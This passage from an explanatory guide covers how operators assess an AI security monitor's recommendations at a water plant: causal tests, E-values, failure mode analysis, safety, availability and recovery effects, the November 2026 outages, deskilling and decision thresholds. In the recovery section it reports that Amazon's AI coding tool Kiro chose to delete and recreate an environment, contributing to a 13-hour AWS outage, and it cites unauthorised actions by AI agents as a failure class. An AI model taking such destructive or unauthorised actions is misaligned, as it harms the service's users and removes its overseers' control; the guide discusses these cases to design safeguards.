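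The strongest test is to change the suspected cause and watch what happens. On a pump that is out of service, the technician could reconnect the laptop five times. If connecting it changed the pump's speed 80% of the time, the chance of five connections with no change would be 0.2^5, or about 0.03%. That result would nearly rule out the connection itself as the cause, but not an intruder who sends commands through the laptop only when he chooses to.

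To test a suspected cause, operators should make a small change that is easy to undo, and make it more than once. If odd pump readings usually pass within five minutes, almost any action will seem to fix them. But if the odd readings return each time the operators reconnect the controller and stop each time they disconnect it, coincidence is much less likely.

### How strong would a hidden common cause have to be?

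Experiments are often impossible, leaving operators with only past records. They can then use the E-value to calculate how strong an unmeasured common cause would have to be to produce the whole association. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* explains that VanderWeele and Ding introduced the E-value in 2016. The calculation starts from the risk ratio (RR), which is the risk in one group divided by the risk in another.

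E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Suppose another pump changes speed on 3% of nights when a laptop connects and 1% of nights when none does. The risk ratio is 3, and the E-value is 3 + √6, or about 5.4. To explain the association completely, a hidden common cause would need a risk ratio of at least 5.4 with both the laptop connections and the speed changes. If one link is stronger, the other can be weaker, but both must be above 3. When the risk ratio is below 1, the analyst inverts it first, so halving a risk counts as a ratio of 2 and gives an E-value of 3.4.

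A high E-value does not prove that the laptop is the cause, because a common cause strong enough to explain the association may exist. In the table of 1,000 nights, the risk ratio is about 78 and the E-value about 155, yet power dips explain the whole association. The operators have to judge whether such a strong common cause is plausible, and it is at a plant where everything runs on the same electricity. The E-value also does not account for reverse causation or selection. It would not have exposed the error in the pneumonia project either, because intensive care was a result of the patients' asthma, not a hidden cause of it.

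VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, accept that people can misuse the E-value. They also cite a count of 69 papers that did not report one, 52 of which apparently did not discuss unmeasured common causes at all. Most AI recommendations probably don't discuss them either, so calculating an E-value may be useful just because it prompts the operators to name a common cause and look for it.

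### When a correlation is enough to act on

Testing for a cause takes time, which an intruder could use to do more damage. An operator might reasonably object that a reliable correlation is enough to act on in an emergency. Smoke alarms do not cause fires, but people are right to leave a building when an alarm sounds rather than first investigate why.

The objection holds for actions that help whatever the cause is. Leaving the building protects people from the fire, but switching off the alarm would protect them only if the alarm were causing the fire. The operators can likewise sort their options by whether each one depends on a particular cause.

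| Action | Does its benefit depend on the suspected cause? | Is a reliable correlation enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Send someone to the pump | No | Yes |
| Start the standby pump if pressure falls | No | Yes |
| Block the laptop for an hour | Yes | Usually, once they have ruled out the contractor |
| Isolate the controller | Yes | Only if the pump runs safely without the network |
| Replace the controller | Yes | No |

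Blocking the laptop is acceptable because it does little harm if the laptop is not the cause, and the operators can reverse it in a minute. Replacing the controller is expensive and does not fix an electrical fault. Restarting a device falls between the two. It often restores service regardless of the cause, but it may also erase the evidence staff need to find that cause, and the fault may come back.

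Even an action that helps whatever the cause depends on the correlation continuing to hold. If an electrician repairs the power supply, connections from the laptop will stop predicting anything about the pump, and the operators will send people out for no reason. The action itself can also break the correlation. A hospital could have used the asthma pattern to estimate how many pneumonia patients would die next winter under its existing care, but not to choose which of them to send home, because sending them home would change that care.

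## Assessing the effects on safety, availability and recovery

An error in an AI's analysis usually does harm only through what people do, or fail to do, because of it. To assess a failure scenario, operators start with the action and trace its consequences step by step. They ask what the action changes directly, what depends on that, and what would stop the harm from spreading.

Suppose the monitor is wrong about the intruder and the operators isolate a healthy controller. The controller no longer receives the tank's level over the network, so the pump keeps running and would overflow the tank in about three hours. If the float switch works, it sounds a siren before then and someone stops the pump by hand. If it is broken, the water spills onto whatever is beside the tank. Before isolating the controller, the operators therefore need to find out whether the switch works and whether someone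 could reach the pump in time.

Safety is freedom from harm to people, equipment, property or the environment. Availability is the share of time a system delivers its service when needed. Recovery is the return to a known good state after a wrong action or a failure, including the time it takes and any data lost.

The risk table from CISA and ASD's ACSC, mentioned earlier, lists such effects. Six of its ten risks are summarized here.

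| Risk | Effects the agencies list |
|---|---|
| Poor data | Reduced safety and availability |
| Model drift, as the plant moves away from the training data | Reduced safety and availability, lost productivity |
| Output that nobody can explain | Longer recovery, harder troubleshooting, safety risks, reduced availability |
| False alarms that overload operators | Reduced availability, safety risks, financial and reputational loss |
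| Poor fit with existing equipment | Recovery problems, higher maintenance costs |
| Staff who depend on the AI | Dependence on technology, harder troubleshooting |

Of the ten risks, the agencies list a safety effect for eight and an availability effect for six. They mention recovery directly for only two, though for two more they list harder troubleshooting, which would slow recovery. A team that relied on this table alone might therefore give recovery too little attention. The table also doesn't show how severe each effect would be at a particular plant, so each plant needs its own table.

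### Failure mode and effects analysis

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the part-by-part method mentioned earlier, starts with a list of the ways each part of a system could fail. For each failure, the team records the cause, the effect, how staff would detect it, and the control that prevents the failure or limits the damage. Three rows for the water plant might look like this.

| Failure | Cause | Effect | Means of detection | Control |
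|---|---|---|---|---|
| The monitor reports an intruder on a sound controller | A contractor's laptop is missing from the approved list | Operators isolate a healthy pump and pressure may fall | The controller's program matches the stored copy | Compare the two before isolating |
| The monitor misses an intruder at the chlorine pump | He uses an approved laptop | Too much chlorine enters the supply | A chlorine sensor with its own alarm | The sensor also shuts off the dosing pump |
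| Operators isolate the wrong controller | The network map is out of date | The intruder keeps control of the other pump | Commands still reach the address in the alert | Read the address on the controller itself |

An AI system is harder to put into such a table than a valve, which can stick open, stick closed or leak. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), written for Britain's nuclear regulator, says that AI applications generally lack a specification of how they should behave and that their decision-making is opaque. Both problems make hazard analysis very difficult. Adelard recommends considering the whole system around the AI before analysing the AI itself.

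At the water plant, that would mean starting with the pumps, the tank and the operators. The monitor could fail internally in many ways, but the operators see only a few results: a false alert, no alert, a late alert, or an alert about the wrong controller. The team can work out the consequences of each without knowing why the monitor produced it.

Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, adapt FMEA to AI by sorting failures into four levels:

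- Component failures include a wrong prediction or a fabricated claim.
- Operational-loop failures include using an outdated memory, skipping a check or retrying without end.
- Conduct failures include taking an action that nobody authorised.
- Network and governance failures include several AI agents repeating one another's mistake.

The levels help because a review of individual components can miss a failure that happens between them. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure and a language model presents it as current. A technician then follows the wrong procedure, although no single component seems to have failed.

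Pan and colleagues list typical causes, signs and controls for each failure. For unsafe actions, the causes include excessive permissions, a mistaken target and no way to roll back. One sign is an attempted destructive command. The controls include human confirmation and an independent gate that checks each action. Their summary table has no column for effects, probably because the same error does different harm in different places. An invented valve number is a nuisance in a draft report but dangerous in a work order, so the people using the AI have to assess the effects themselves. The paper is a perspective piece and leaves open whether teams using the adapted method find more failures than teams using the ordinary one.

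### Why multiplying scores can mislead

Teams traditionally prioritize failures by scoring each one from 1 to 10 on severity (how bad the effect would be), occurrence (how often the cause arises) and detection (how hard the failure is to notice). They multiply the three scores and start with the failure that has the highest product.

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
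| The monitor misses an intruder who adds too much chlorine | 9 | 2 | 2 | 36 |
| A false alert sends a technician out at night for nothing | 3 | 4 | 4 | 48 |

A team that set its priorities by these products would tackle the wasted journey before the contaminated water. A trivial fault that happens almost constantly, with severity 2, occurrence 9 and detection 2, would score 36, the same as the contamination.

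Multiplying the scores goes wrong because they are only ranks. A severity of 9 is worse than a severity of 3, but not necessarily three times as bad, and it could easily be ten thousand times as bad. Pan and colleagues also multiply when they estimate risk as the probability of a violation times its average severity, which is legitimate if both are real quantities, such as a chance per year and a number of people harmed. They add that most failures of AI agents are benign while some are catastrophic, so the average severity may depend on a few cases that nobody has yet seen.

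The product can also hide how much depends on one safeguard. The contamination gets a detection score of 2 only because the plant has a chlorine sensor. If the sensor fails and the score rises to 9, the product goes from 36 to 162.

The usual reply is to rank failures by severity first, then use occurrence and detection to order those of similar severity. The American and German car industries took a similar approach in their joint FMEA handbook of 2019, which replaced the product of the three ratings with a priority table that gives severity the most weight.

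Ranking by severity can put unlikely disasters at the top of the list while everyday problems wait. The team can partly avoid this by agreeing not to spend time on failures below a set probability. It should also score the worst realistic result of each failure, not just the immediate one. For example, a single wasted journey deserves a 3, but after a hundred of them staff may ignore an important alert.

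### Failures that do harm only together

An FMEA table normally covers one failure per row, so it is poor at finding combinations. Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) describes such a combination. On 12 November 2026, most users of Exchange Online, the company's email service, lost access to their mailboxes. A hidden software defect had coincided with three conditions: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Teams had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. Microsoft says the three conditions together were within normal limits and would have caused no disruption without the defect, which had been harmless for months until they coincided.

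The row for the reduced capacity would probably have listed "other servers take over" as the control, and normally that would have been right. This time, the control caused the next failure, because moving work from failed servers to healthy ones overloaded the healthy ones too.

A table with 20 failures contains 190 pairs and 1,140 sets of three, so no team can check every combination. It is quicker to start with a serious harm and work backwards to everything that would have to go wrong for it to happen. The tank overflows only if the pump keeps running, the siren stays silent or nobody responds to it, and nobody notices the water in time. The team can then look for anything that would cause several of these at once, such as a power cut.

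Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of components without evidence that they fail independently. They cite recent experiments in which AI agents built on the same model often failed together. Acting on an AI recommendation can also make components fail together. For example, if an unregistered laptop connects to a pump and its standby, the monitor may raise a false alert about both. Operators who then isolate both controllers lose both pumps because of one missing entry in a list. A sensible rule would be never to isolate a pump and its standby based on the same evidence.

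### Safety: who could be harmed, and what still protects them

For each scenario, the team asks who or what could be harmed. At the water plant, this includes the people who drink the water, a hospital that needs a steady supply, the technician next to the pump, and the pump itself. The team then asks which protections would still work after the recommended action. Isolating the controller silences any alarm it relays to the control room, but the float switch's siren still works.

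Whether stopping is safe depends on the system, although people commonly assume that it is. The disruption to US air traffic control on 13 November 2026 illustrates this. According to MPR News' *FAA leader says ground stop caused by bad installation of new router* (2026), radar and communications became unreliable at 17 key facilities, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures nationwide. Aircraft at the gate could stay there, but those already in the air could not stop, so their passengers depended on whatever equipment still worked. Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026) reports that some radio frequencies and radar feeds still worked, and that about 3,500 airborne aircraft landed safely.

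Stopping a water pump, like stopping an aircraft's engines in flight, can be unsafe. If the pump stops, the hospital runs short of water and firefighters may find no pressure in the hydrants. The operators therefore need to know what state is safe for this pump tonight. That may be running slowly under local control.

Losing a service can also harm people who seem unconnected to it. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports that the email outage affected hundreds of British hospitals, surgeries and community services. Some of them cancelled operations, and the outage also disrupted urgent cancer referrals. A team that classed email only as an office convenience would have missed these effects.

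### Availability: how often it fails, and for how long

Engineers calculate availability from two averages. The mean time between failures (MTBF) is how long the system runs before it fails, and the mean time to repair (MTTR) is how long it then takes to get it working again.

Availability = MTBF / (MTBF + MTTR)

If a pump fails once every 1,000 hours of running, its availability depends heavily on the repair time.

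| Time between failures | Repair time | Availability | Hours lost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 hours | 2 hours | 99.8% | 17 |
| 1,000 hours | 13 hours | 98.7% | 112 |
| 6,500 hours | 13 hours | 99.8% | 17 |

As the last row shows, a plant that needs 13 hours for a repair instead of two has to make failures six and a half times rarer to keep the same availability.

A wrong recommendation can worsen either average. A false positive adds an unnecessary stoppage, and a misleading correlation lengthens the repair because staff investigate the wrong cause. Over the 10,000 checks used earlier, the monitor raises about 109 alerts. If the operators isolate the controller every time, and each isolation stops the pump for three hours, they lose 327 of 240,000 hours, 300 of them to false alerts. If nothing else stopped the pump, its availability would be 99.86%. Cutting each stop to 90 minutes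 would save as much time as halving the number of alerts, and may be easier.

An availability of 99.86% can still include a serious outage, because the figure doesn't account for when the downtime occurs or who needs the service then. Three hours without a pump matter little at night with a full tank, but a great deal during a fire. By the same arithmetic, the Microsoft outage of 23 hours and 50 minutes would leave a service with 99.7% availability for the year if nothing else went wrong.

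The team should also measure the service people use, which is water at the tap. If the standby pump starts within a minute, households will not notice that the main pump has stopped. But while the main pump is out there is no spare, so a failure that would normally go unnoticed could cut off the supply.

### Recovery: whether the action can be undone

To assess recovery, the operators ask whether they could undo the action, whether anyone has tested the procedure for undoing it, how long that would take, and how much data they would lose. They can answer these questions before knowing whether the monitor is right.

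| Action | How to undo it | Likely time | What may be lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block the laptop | Remove the block | A minute | A contractor's unfinished change |
| Isolate the controller | Reconnect it and raise the pressure slowly | An hour | Readings from the time it was disconnected |
| Reload the stored program | Load the previous program, if someone saved it first | Two hours | Changes made since the stored copy |
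| Wipe the controller and rebuild it | There is no earlier state to return to | A day or more | Unsaved settings and traces of an intruder |

Saving the controller's present program takes a few minutes and makes the third action reversible. The saved copy may also contain an intruder's changes, so staff should keep it as evidence and not treat it as a clean backup.

A 13-hour interruption at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in December 2025 involved a drastic action of this kind. The Financial Times reported that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, had chosen to delete and recreate an environment (the software and settings in which a service runs). Amazon replied that the cause was user error, citing the misconfigured role mentioned earlier.

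The two accounts are compatible, since a tool can choose a destructive action and a person's mistake can leave it free to carry that action out. The remedies are also much the same under either account. Narrower permissions would have kept the tool from deleting the environment, and a required confirmation would have let somebody ask how long the rebuild would take. Deleting and recreating can be sensible for a test environment that comes back in five minutes, but it is reckless for a live service if nobody has timed the rebuild.

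A backup that nobody has restored is another untested assumption. The file may be damaged, it may belong to an older controller, or the only person who knows the password may have left. The water plant can test the backup by loading it onto a spare controller, using that controller to run a pump, and timing the whole job. A restore loses any changes made since the last backup, so with weekly backups it loses up to seven days of changes, and three and a half on average.

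Recovery also tends to take longer than the repair, as the Microsoft outage showed. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) gives the times from the company's final report. Engineers needed three hours to establish that the problem was a shortage of working servers and not a surge in traffic. It took another 12 hours for a fix to reverse the faulty change on part of the capacity. The rest took almost nine more hours because each server had to go through five steps, including two restarts.

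Microsoft had rollback tools, but IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors* reports that they could not quickly reverse a defect introduced months earlier. Restored servers also failed again under the backlog of traffic. A water plant could have a similar problem if it reopened the supply to a whole town whose pipes were empty. In both cases, staff have to restore service in stages, which takes longer than they would expect from a test on one machine.

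As a precaution, Microsoft extended the period during which its systems retried undelivered messages from 24 hours to 48. This probably limited the loss of data, because the outage came within ten minutes of the original limit. Microsoft found that no business messages were permanently lost.

Forrester, a research firm, advises companies to rehearse incidents in which a dependency only partly works, and to measure how well their rollbacks perform, according to ITPro's *Analysts dispel ‘conspiracy theories’ surrounding recent tech outages*. A measured rollback time is more useful to an operator than a target in a plan.

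### When the three effects conflict

The best action for safety, availability or recovery is often bad for one of the others. The ground stop protected passengers by interrupting air service. The FAA counted about 12,462 cancelled flights that day, although it said the stop did not directly cause all of them. Recovery took much longer than the stop because airlines had to move aircraft and crews back into position over the weekend.

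The water plant faces several conflicts of this sort:

- Isolating the controller may keep an intruder from harming people, but it may also stop the water.
- Saving the controller's program first makes recovery easier, but it gives the intruder a few more minutes.
- Restarting everything at once brings the water back sooner, but it may burst a pipe.
- Wiping the controller removes the intruder's changes, but it also removes the evidence of how he got in.

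"Safety first" settles some of these conflicts, since nobody should risk a burst main to save ten minutes. The rule does not settle the first conflict, because either choice could harm people, through tampered equipment or a hospital left without water. The operators have to compare those harms and how likely each one is.

Sometimes they can avoid the conflict by changing the order of the steps. If they start the standby pump before isolating the controller, the town keeps its water whether or not the alert is true. They could also send someone to put the pump under local control first. Both take a little time, so these options work best when the worst thing the intruder could do would also take a while to cause damage.

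### Four errors and three effects at the water plant

The team can now put the four scenarios for the alert into one grid.

| Error | Safety | Availability | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive: nobody has touched the controller | A sudden stop sends a surge through the pipes, and low pressure may draw in dirty water | The pump is out for about three hours if it needs the network | Staff reconnect it and raise the pressure in about an hour, with little data lost |
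| False negative: the intruder also controls the workstation that programs the pumps | He can change the chlorine dose, and the next laboratory sample may be a day away | He can stop several pumps at a moment of his choosing | Every controller is suspect, and so is every backup made since he broke in, so recovery may take days |
| Incorrect assumption: a contractor is halfway through changing the settings | The pump may start unexpectedly or run outside its limits while she is beside it | The pump stays out until she finishes or goes back to the old settings | The stored copy does not include her changes, so she may have to repeat them |
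| Misleading correlation: a power dip restarted the pump and the laptop | The electrical fault remains and could injure someone or start a fire | The next dip stops the pump again, and perhaps the standby too | Reconnecting is easy, but staff have lost hours looking for an intruder |

The false negative row has the worst entries, and isolating the one controller addresses none of them. The operators should therefore check the workstation tonight, even if they confirm the intruder at the pump.

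The team should pick out the unacceptable cells and ask what would change them, rather than give each cell a number and add up the rows. Adding would bring back the problem with multiplied scores, because a row with three moderate effects could outrank a row with one disaster. For the false negative, the chlorine sensor improves the safety cell more than any adjustment to the monitor would. Keeping some backups offline, where an intruder cannot reach them, improves the recovery cell.

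Some cells will also be hard to fill in because the team does not know the plant well enough. If nobody knows how long the pump would be out of service, that time is worth measuring on a quiet day.

### The outages of November 2026: true findings and harmful fixes

All four rows of the grid involve an error in the analysis. But a fix can also cause damage even when the AI is right about the problem. Several people offered this explanation for a series of outages in November 2026, which affected Microsoft 365, US air traffic control, large American banks and an internal communications system at the National Security Agency (NSA).

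AI models had become very good at finding software flaws, and companies were hurrying to patch these flaws before attackers could use them. In *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team links botched patches to outages at the NSA and banks. Forlini also cites a Washington Sun report that bank chief executives and the NSA had told Congress the same thing.

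The number of fixes makes this plausible. *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages* (Vicens and Anand, 2026) cites a count by the security firm Qualys that Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 flaws that month, nearly 20 times as many as a year before. Suppose each fix independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking something important. A company applying 60 fixes would have about a 6% chance of at least one breakage, and a company applying 1,200 would have about a 70% chance. The 1 in 1,000 figure is invented and one update often contains many fixes, but a large number of patches that are each unlikely to cause harm can together pose a serious risk.

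For two of the largest outages, though, the organisations concerned gave other causes. Microsoft ruled out both a cyberattack and the use of AI tools. Its defect came from an earlier fix, which gives the patching theory some superficial support, but the problem looks more like unrealistic testing than a rushed patch. Microsoft began deploying the fix in July, spread it over several weeks, and saw no trouble for more than three months. Its load tests missed the defect because they used different traffic and less powerful hardware. Nothing in Microsoft's account suggests that an AI found the flaw the fix was meant to repair.

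The FAA traced its own failure to a new router at a site in El Dorado, Arkansas. Its administrator, Bryan Bedford, told Congress on 1 December that a technician had tried and failed to install the router in October. The technician came back on 13 November and, not knowing that the fibre-optic line was faulty, "forced it through". Messages then flooded the network over a backup copper line. The contractor, L3Harris, instead blamed two incompatible types of router, and said a recent switch from copper to fibre had made the problem worse.

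These accounts may describe the same failure from different perspectives, but the matter is unresolved. FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says* calls the FAA's analysis preliminary. On 2 December the transportation secretary requested an independent investigation of L3Harris's management of the network. Neither account involves patching a flaw that an AI had found.

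The explanation is therefore most credible for the banks and the NSA, although the evidence there is what officials and executives reportedly said, not a detailed timeline like Microsoft's. The head of the US bank regulator called the JPMorgan outage "an isolated incident", and the director of national intelligence saw no indication that the outages were related. Neither remark rules out bad patches. Two banks could each install a different bad patch in the same week, so the shared timing proves little, as with the laptop and the pump.

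Experts also disagree about whether rushed patching is a mistake. Amit Shah, who runs InstaLILY AI, told Fortune that the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". He calls this a failure of implementation. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance agrees that teams lack time to test everything, but sees the disruption as a necessary phase. He compares it to closing a cracked bridge for repairs rather than letting it collapse.

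Whether a patch can wait for a test depends largely on how soon attackers would use the flaw it fixes. VulnCheck, a firm that tracks such flaws, counted 100,000 disclosed in 2026, of which 1,363 (about 1.4%) were known to have been exploited. Most patches could therefore probably have waited for a test. But nobody knows in advance exactly which flaws attackers will exploit, and some that they left alone may have been safe only because companies patched them quickly. Steinhauer's comparison works best for a flaw that attackers are already using, but Shah's complaint applies to all flaws, since a team can at least list what a patch touches before installing it.

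A plant or company can therefore add a fifth scenario to the usual four, in which the finding is true, the team applies the recommended fix, and the fix breaks something else. To prepare for this, the operators can decide in advance how they would remove the fix and try it on one pump before the others.

### Losing the skill that recovery depends on

Many recovery plans end with a switch to manual control. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend mechanisms that return a plant to manual control or conventional automation when the AI fails. They also warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they would need to carry out such a plan well.

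There is some measured evidence of this in medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared 1,443 colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, some in the three months before the centres introduced an AI that points out possible growths and the rest in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards.

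The drop is large for such a short time, and the doctors were experienced. But the researchers did not assign examinations to the two periods at random, so the patients or the doctors' workload may also have changed. The study is a good reason to measure unaided performance in other jobs, but it isn't enough evidence to predict how much a pump operator's unaided performance would fall.

Research on airline pilots suggests that some skills fade more than others. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) reports a simulator study of 16 pilots. They could still scan their instruments and fly reasonably well by hand, but had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. How well they kept these mental skills seemed to depend on how closely they normally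 followed what the automation was doing.

If the same holds at the water plant, an operator may remember how to turn the hand switch but forget how quickly the tank fills, or fail to notice that a gauge has stuck. A drill that only tests the switch would not reveal these problems. In a better drill, an operator would run the pump for a few hours without the monitor or the control room's display and keep the tank within its limits, while a colleague stands ready to step in.

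The plant should record how long each drill takes. If lost skill turned the two-hour repair in the earlier example into a four-hour one, availability would fall from 99.8% to 99.6% even if the pump failed no more often. The operators would also need to use the longer repair time when estimating the possible consequences of a wrong recommendation.

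## Deciding whether to act, check first or hold

The operators need to know the chance that the alert is true as well as the possible harm, because a severe consequence may be very unlikely. The earlier calculation put that chance at 8.3%. With both estimates, the operators can choose to isolate the controller now, check first, or hold, which means leaving the controller connected and running the plant as usual.

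### The action threshold

Suppose isolating an uncompromised controller costs the plant $400,000, and leaving a compromised one connected costs $2 million. Each figure is the extra loss from making the wrong choice, so it excludes costs that arise either way. For example, an intruder left alone might do $2.3 million of damage, but cleaning up the intrusion would cost $300,000 even if the operators isolated the controller at once. The mistake therefore costs the difference, $2 million.

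Write *p* for the chance that the finding is true, C_FP for the cost of acting on a false finding, and C_FN for the cost of not acting on a true one. The average losses over many such alerts, called expected losses, are:

Isolating: (1 − p) × C_FP

Holding: p × C_FN

The two are equal at the action threshold, p*:

p* = C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

For the water plant this gives 400,000 / 2,400,000, or 16.7%. At 8.3%, the expected loss is about $367,000 from isolating and about $165,000 from holding, so the alert alone does not justify isolation.

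If starting the standby pump first cuts the cost of a needless isolation to $40,000, the threshold falls to 2% and the operators should isolate after all, even though the monitor is no more reliable than before.

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer introduced this threshold to medicine in 1975. Their example was a patient with pain in the lower right abdomen who might need an operation for appendicitis. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the formula as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. Replacing B with C_FN and H with C_FP gives the formula above.

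The calculation is simple, but people often get the inputs wrong by assuming that the action always works. *Threshold analysis in the presence of both the diagnostic and the therapeutic risk* (2017) extends the method to treatments that sometimes fail. If 40% of intruders had a second way into the plant, isolating the controller would prevent only $1.2 million of loss on average, and the threshold for acting would rise to 25%.

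Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the same outcome in both the probability and the cost. Suppose half of all intruders do $4 million of damage and the rest do none. The operators can multiply the 8.3% chance of a compromise by an average cost of $2 million, or the 4.1% chance of damage by a cost of $4 million. If they multiply 4.1% by $2 million, they count the harmless intrusions twice and mistakenly halve the expected loss.

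The threshold also depends on the circumstances. *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis* (Boyles, Lynen and colleagues, 2020) discusses an infection that kills nearly everyone who goes untreated. It cites a study of adults with HIV in which the probability of meningitis needed to start treatment ranged from 51.4% for a very stable patient to 0% for a very unstable one. At the water plant, a large fire would raise the threshold to 60% if a needless isolation during it would cost $3 million, while an intruder already changing the chlorine dose would lower it.

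Djulbegovic and colleagues say doctors have made little use of the formula because its thresholds typically seem implausibly far from those they apply in practice. They suggest that people have misapplied it and left out patients' own values. A strange threshold is therefore a reason to recheck how much harm each kind of error would do, though it may also mean the usual practice is wrong.

### What a check is worth

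Suppose an engineer can test the controller directly with a portable instrument. The test detects 90% of compromised controllers and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. It is independent of the monitor, meaning it does not share the monitor's data, model or premises.

Of the plant's 109 alerts, 9 involve compromised controllers. The test flags about 8 of those, along with 5 of the 100 sound ones. A positive result therefore raises the chance of a compromise from 8.3% to about 62%, and a negative result lowers it to about 1%. The operators should isolate after a positive result, which puts the chance above the 16.7% threshold, and hold after a negative one, which leaves it below. They would still isolate 5 sound controllers and miss about 1 compromised one.

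| Mistake after the test | Chance per alert | Cost | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive result, but the controller is sound | 4.6% | $400,000 | $18,000 |
| Negative result, but the controller is compromised | 0.8% | $2 million | $17,000 |

The test cuts the expected loss from $165,000 to about $35,000, so it is worth up to $130,000, less its price and the cost of any delay. No check could be worth more than $165,000, the whole expected loss without one. If isolation cost only $40,000, the same test would be worth about $18,000, because the operators could isolate cheaply straight away.

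Decision theorists call the expected improvement in a decision from learning more the value of information. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea, which it traces to Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961 and Howard in 1966, to AI agents that can ask a user questions before acting. An agent asks only if the expected improvement is greater than the penalty for asking. One test mixed guessing an animal, worth 1 point, with diagnosing a patient, worth 10. With a small penalty per question, this method scored 14.14. The best version of a rule that asked whenever the model's confidence was below a fixed level scored 11.49, because it required the same confidence for both tasks despite the different stakes. Across all the tests, the method matched or beat the best fixed rule in 18 of 20 conditions. The tests used GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now old, and the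 method relied on the models' own probability estimates.

A check has value only if its result could change the action. In *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), Pauker and Kassirer set two thresholds for the probability of disease. A doctor should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the upper one, and test only in between. The next table applies this approach to the water plant at the four base rates used earlier.

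| Base rate | Chance the alert is true | After a positive test | After a negative test | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 99% | 51% | Isolate now |
| 1 in 100 | 48% | 94% | 9% | Test first |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8% | 62% | 1% | Test first |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 14% | 0.1% | Hold |

At a base rate of 1 in 10, the chance of an intruder is still 51% after a negative test, so the operators would isolate anyway. At 1 in 10,000, a positive test leaves the chance below the 16.7% threshold for isolating. A free test would be worth doing if the chance of an intruder before testing was between 1.1% and 65.5%. If the test cost $10,000, that range would narrow to 1.6–64%.

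People can give a negative test too much weight. Boyles and colleagues describe an example in which doctors should treat for tuberculous meningitis whenever its probability exceeds 2%, and a negative test divides the odds of disease by ten. Reading from a chart, they conclude that a patient whose probability was above 20% before the test needs treatment even if the result is negative (the exact figure is about 17%). They worry that doctors might withhold treatment after a negative result.

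They also point out that the model covers only one disease. A test that cannot change the decision about tuberculosis may still lead doctors to look for another infection. Similarly, a test that could not change the decision to isolate might still be worth doing if it could reveal an electrical fault.

How much harm a delay does depends on what the operators would do without the check. At 8.3% they would hold, so by waiting for the result they lose very little that they would otherwise have saved. Testing would still be better than holding unless the intruder had more than about an 88% chance of doing his damage before the result arrived. At 48% they would isolate now, and testing first is worthwhile only if the chance of damage before the result is below about 12%.

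*Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) has a simpler rule for an AI that can look something up before answering a question. The AI should look it up if its expected accuracy afterwards, discounted for delay, is at least its accuracy now. If a lookup would raise accuracy from 70% to 90%, a 10% discount reduces the 90% to 81%, so the AI should look it up, but a 25% discount reduces it to 67.5%, so the AI should answer at once. The rule suits trivia better than water plants because it treats all wrong answers as equally bad.

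An AI may also be poor at choosing what to check. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 43 planning tasks in which a simulated operator held some of the facts. In one task, a vehicle's 10:00 deadline changed the best plan, but a similar deadline for another vehicle made no difference. The models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of similar facts that did not. Their first plans were unworkable in 58% to 98% of tasks, compared with 5% to 28% when they had all the facts at the start.

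The operator answered only questions about specific objects, so the models learned nothing by asking "any other constraints?" A real colleague might be more forthcoming. Still, if the water plant's AI suggests a check, the operators should ask which of its results would change what they do.

### Deciding without reliable probabilities

If the operators do not trust the 8.3% estimate, they can work out the probability at which their choice would change, then judge whether the true probability is above or below it. Here the threshold is 16.7%. After an alert, the probability of compromise would be that high if about one check in 450 involved a compromised controller. If the operators are confident that compromises are much rarer than that, they can rule out isolating the controller on the alert alone without knowing the exact rate.

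They can do the same with the costs. If the chance of compromise is 8.3%, isolation becomes the better choice when a needless isolation costs less than about $180,000, or when a missed compromise costs more than about $4.4 million. This method can't be used to settle the decision when the plausible range includes the value at which the better choice changes. People who already favour one action may also adjust their estimates to support it.

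Another method compares the worst regrets, without using the probability of the intruder. The regret of a choice is how much worse it turns out than the best choice would have. In 1951, the economist and statistician Leonard Savage proposed choosing the option whose largest regret is smallest, a rule known as minimax regret. Tang and colleagues use it to measure how much a missing fact matters. The last row of the table below averages over the test's errors and leaves out its cost.

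| Choice | Regret if the controller is sound | Regret if it is compromised | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolate now | $400,000 | $0 | $400,000 |
| Hold | $0 | $2 million | $2 million |
| Test, then follow the result | $20,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |

Testing is the best option. If no test is available, minimax regret favours isolating, even if the chance of an intruder is one in a million. Over the 109 alerts, isolating every time would cost the plant $40 million in needless stoppages, while holding every time would cost $18 million in missed compromises. Minimax regret is therefore most useful when the operators have no idea of the probability, which is uncommon.

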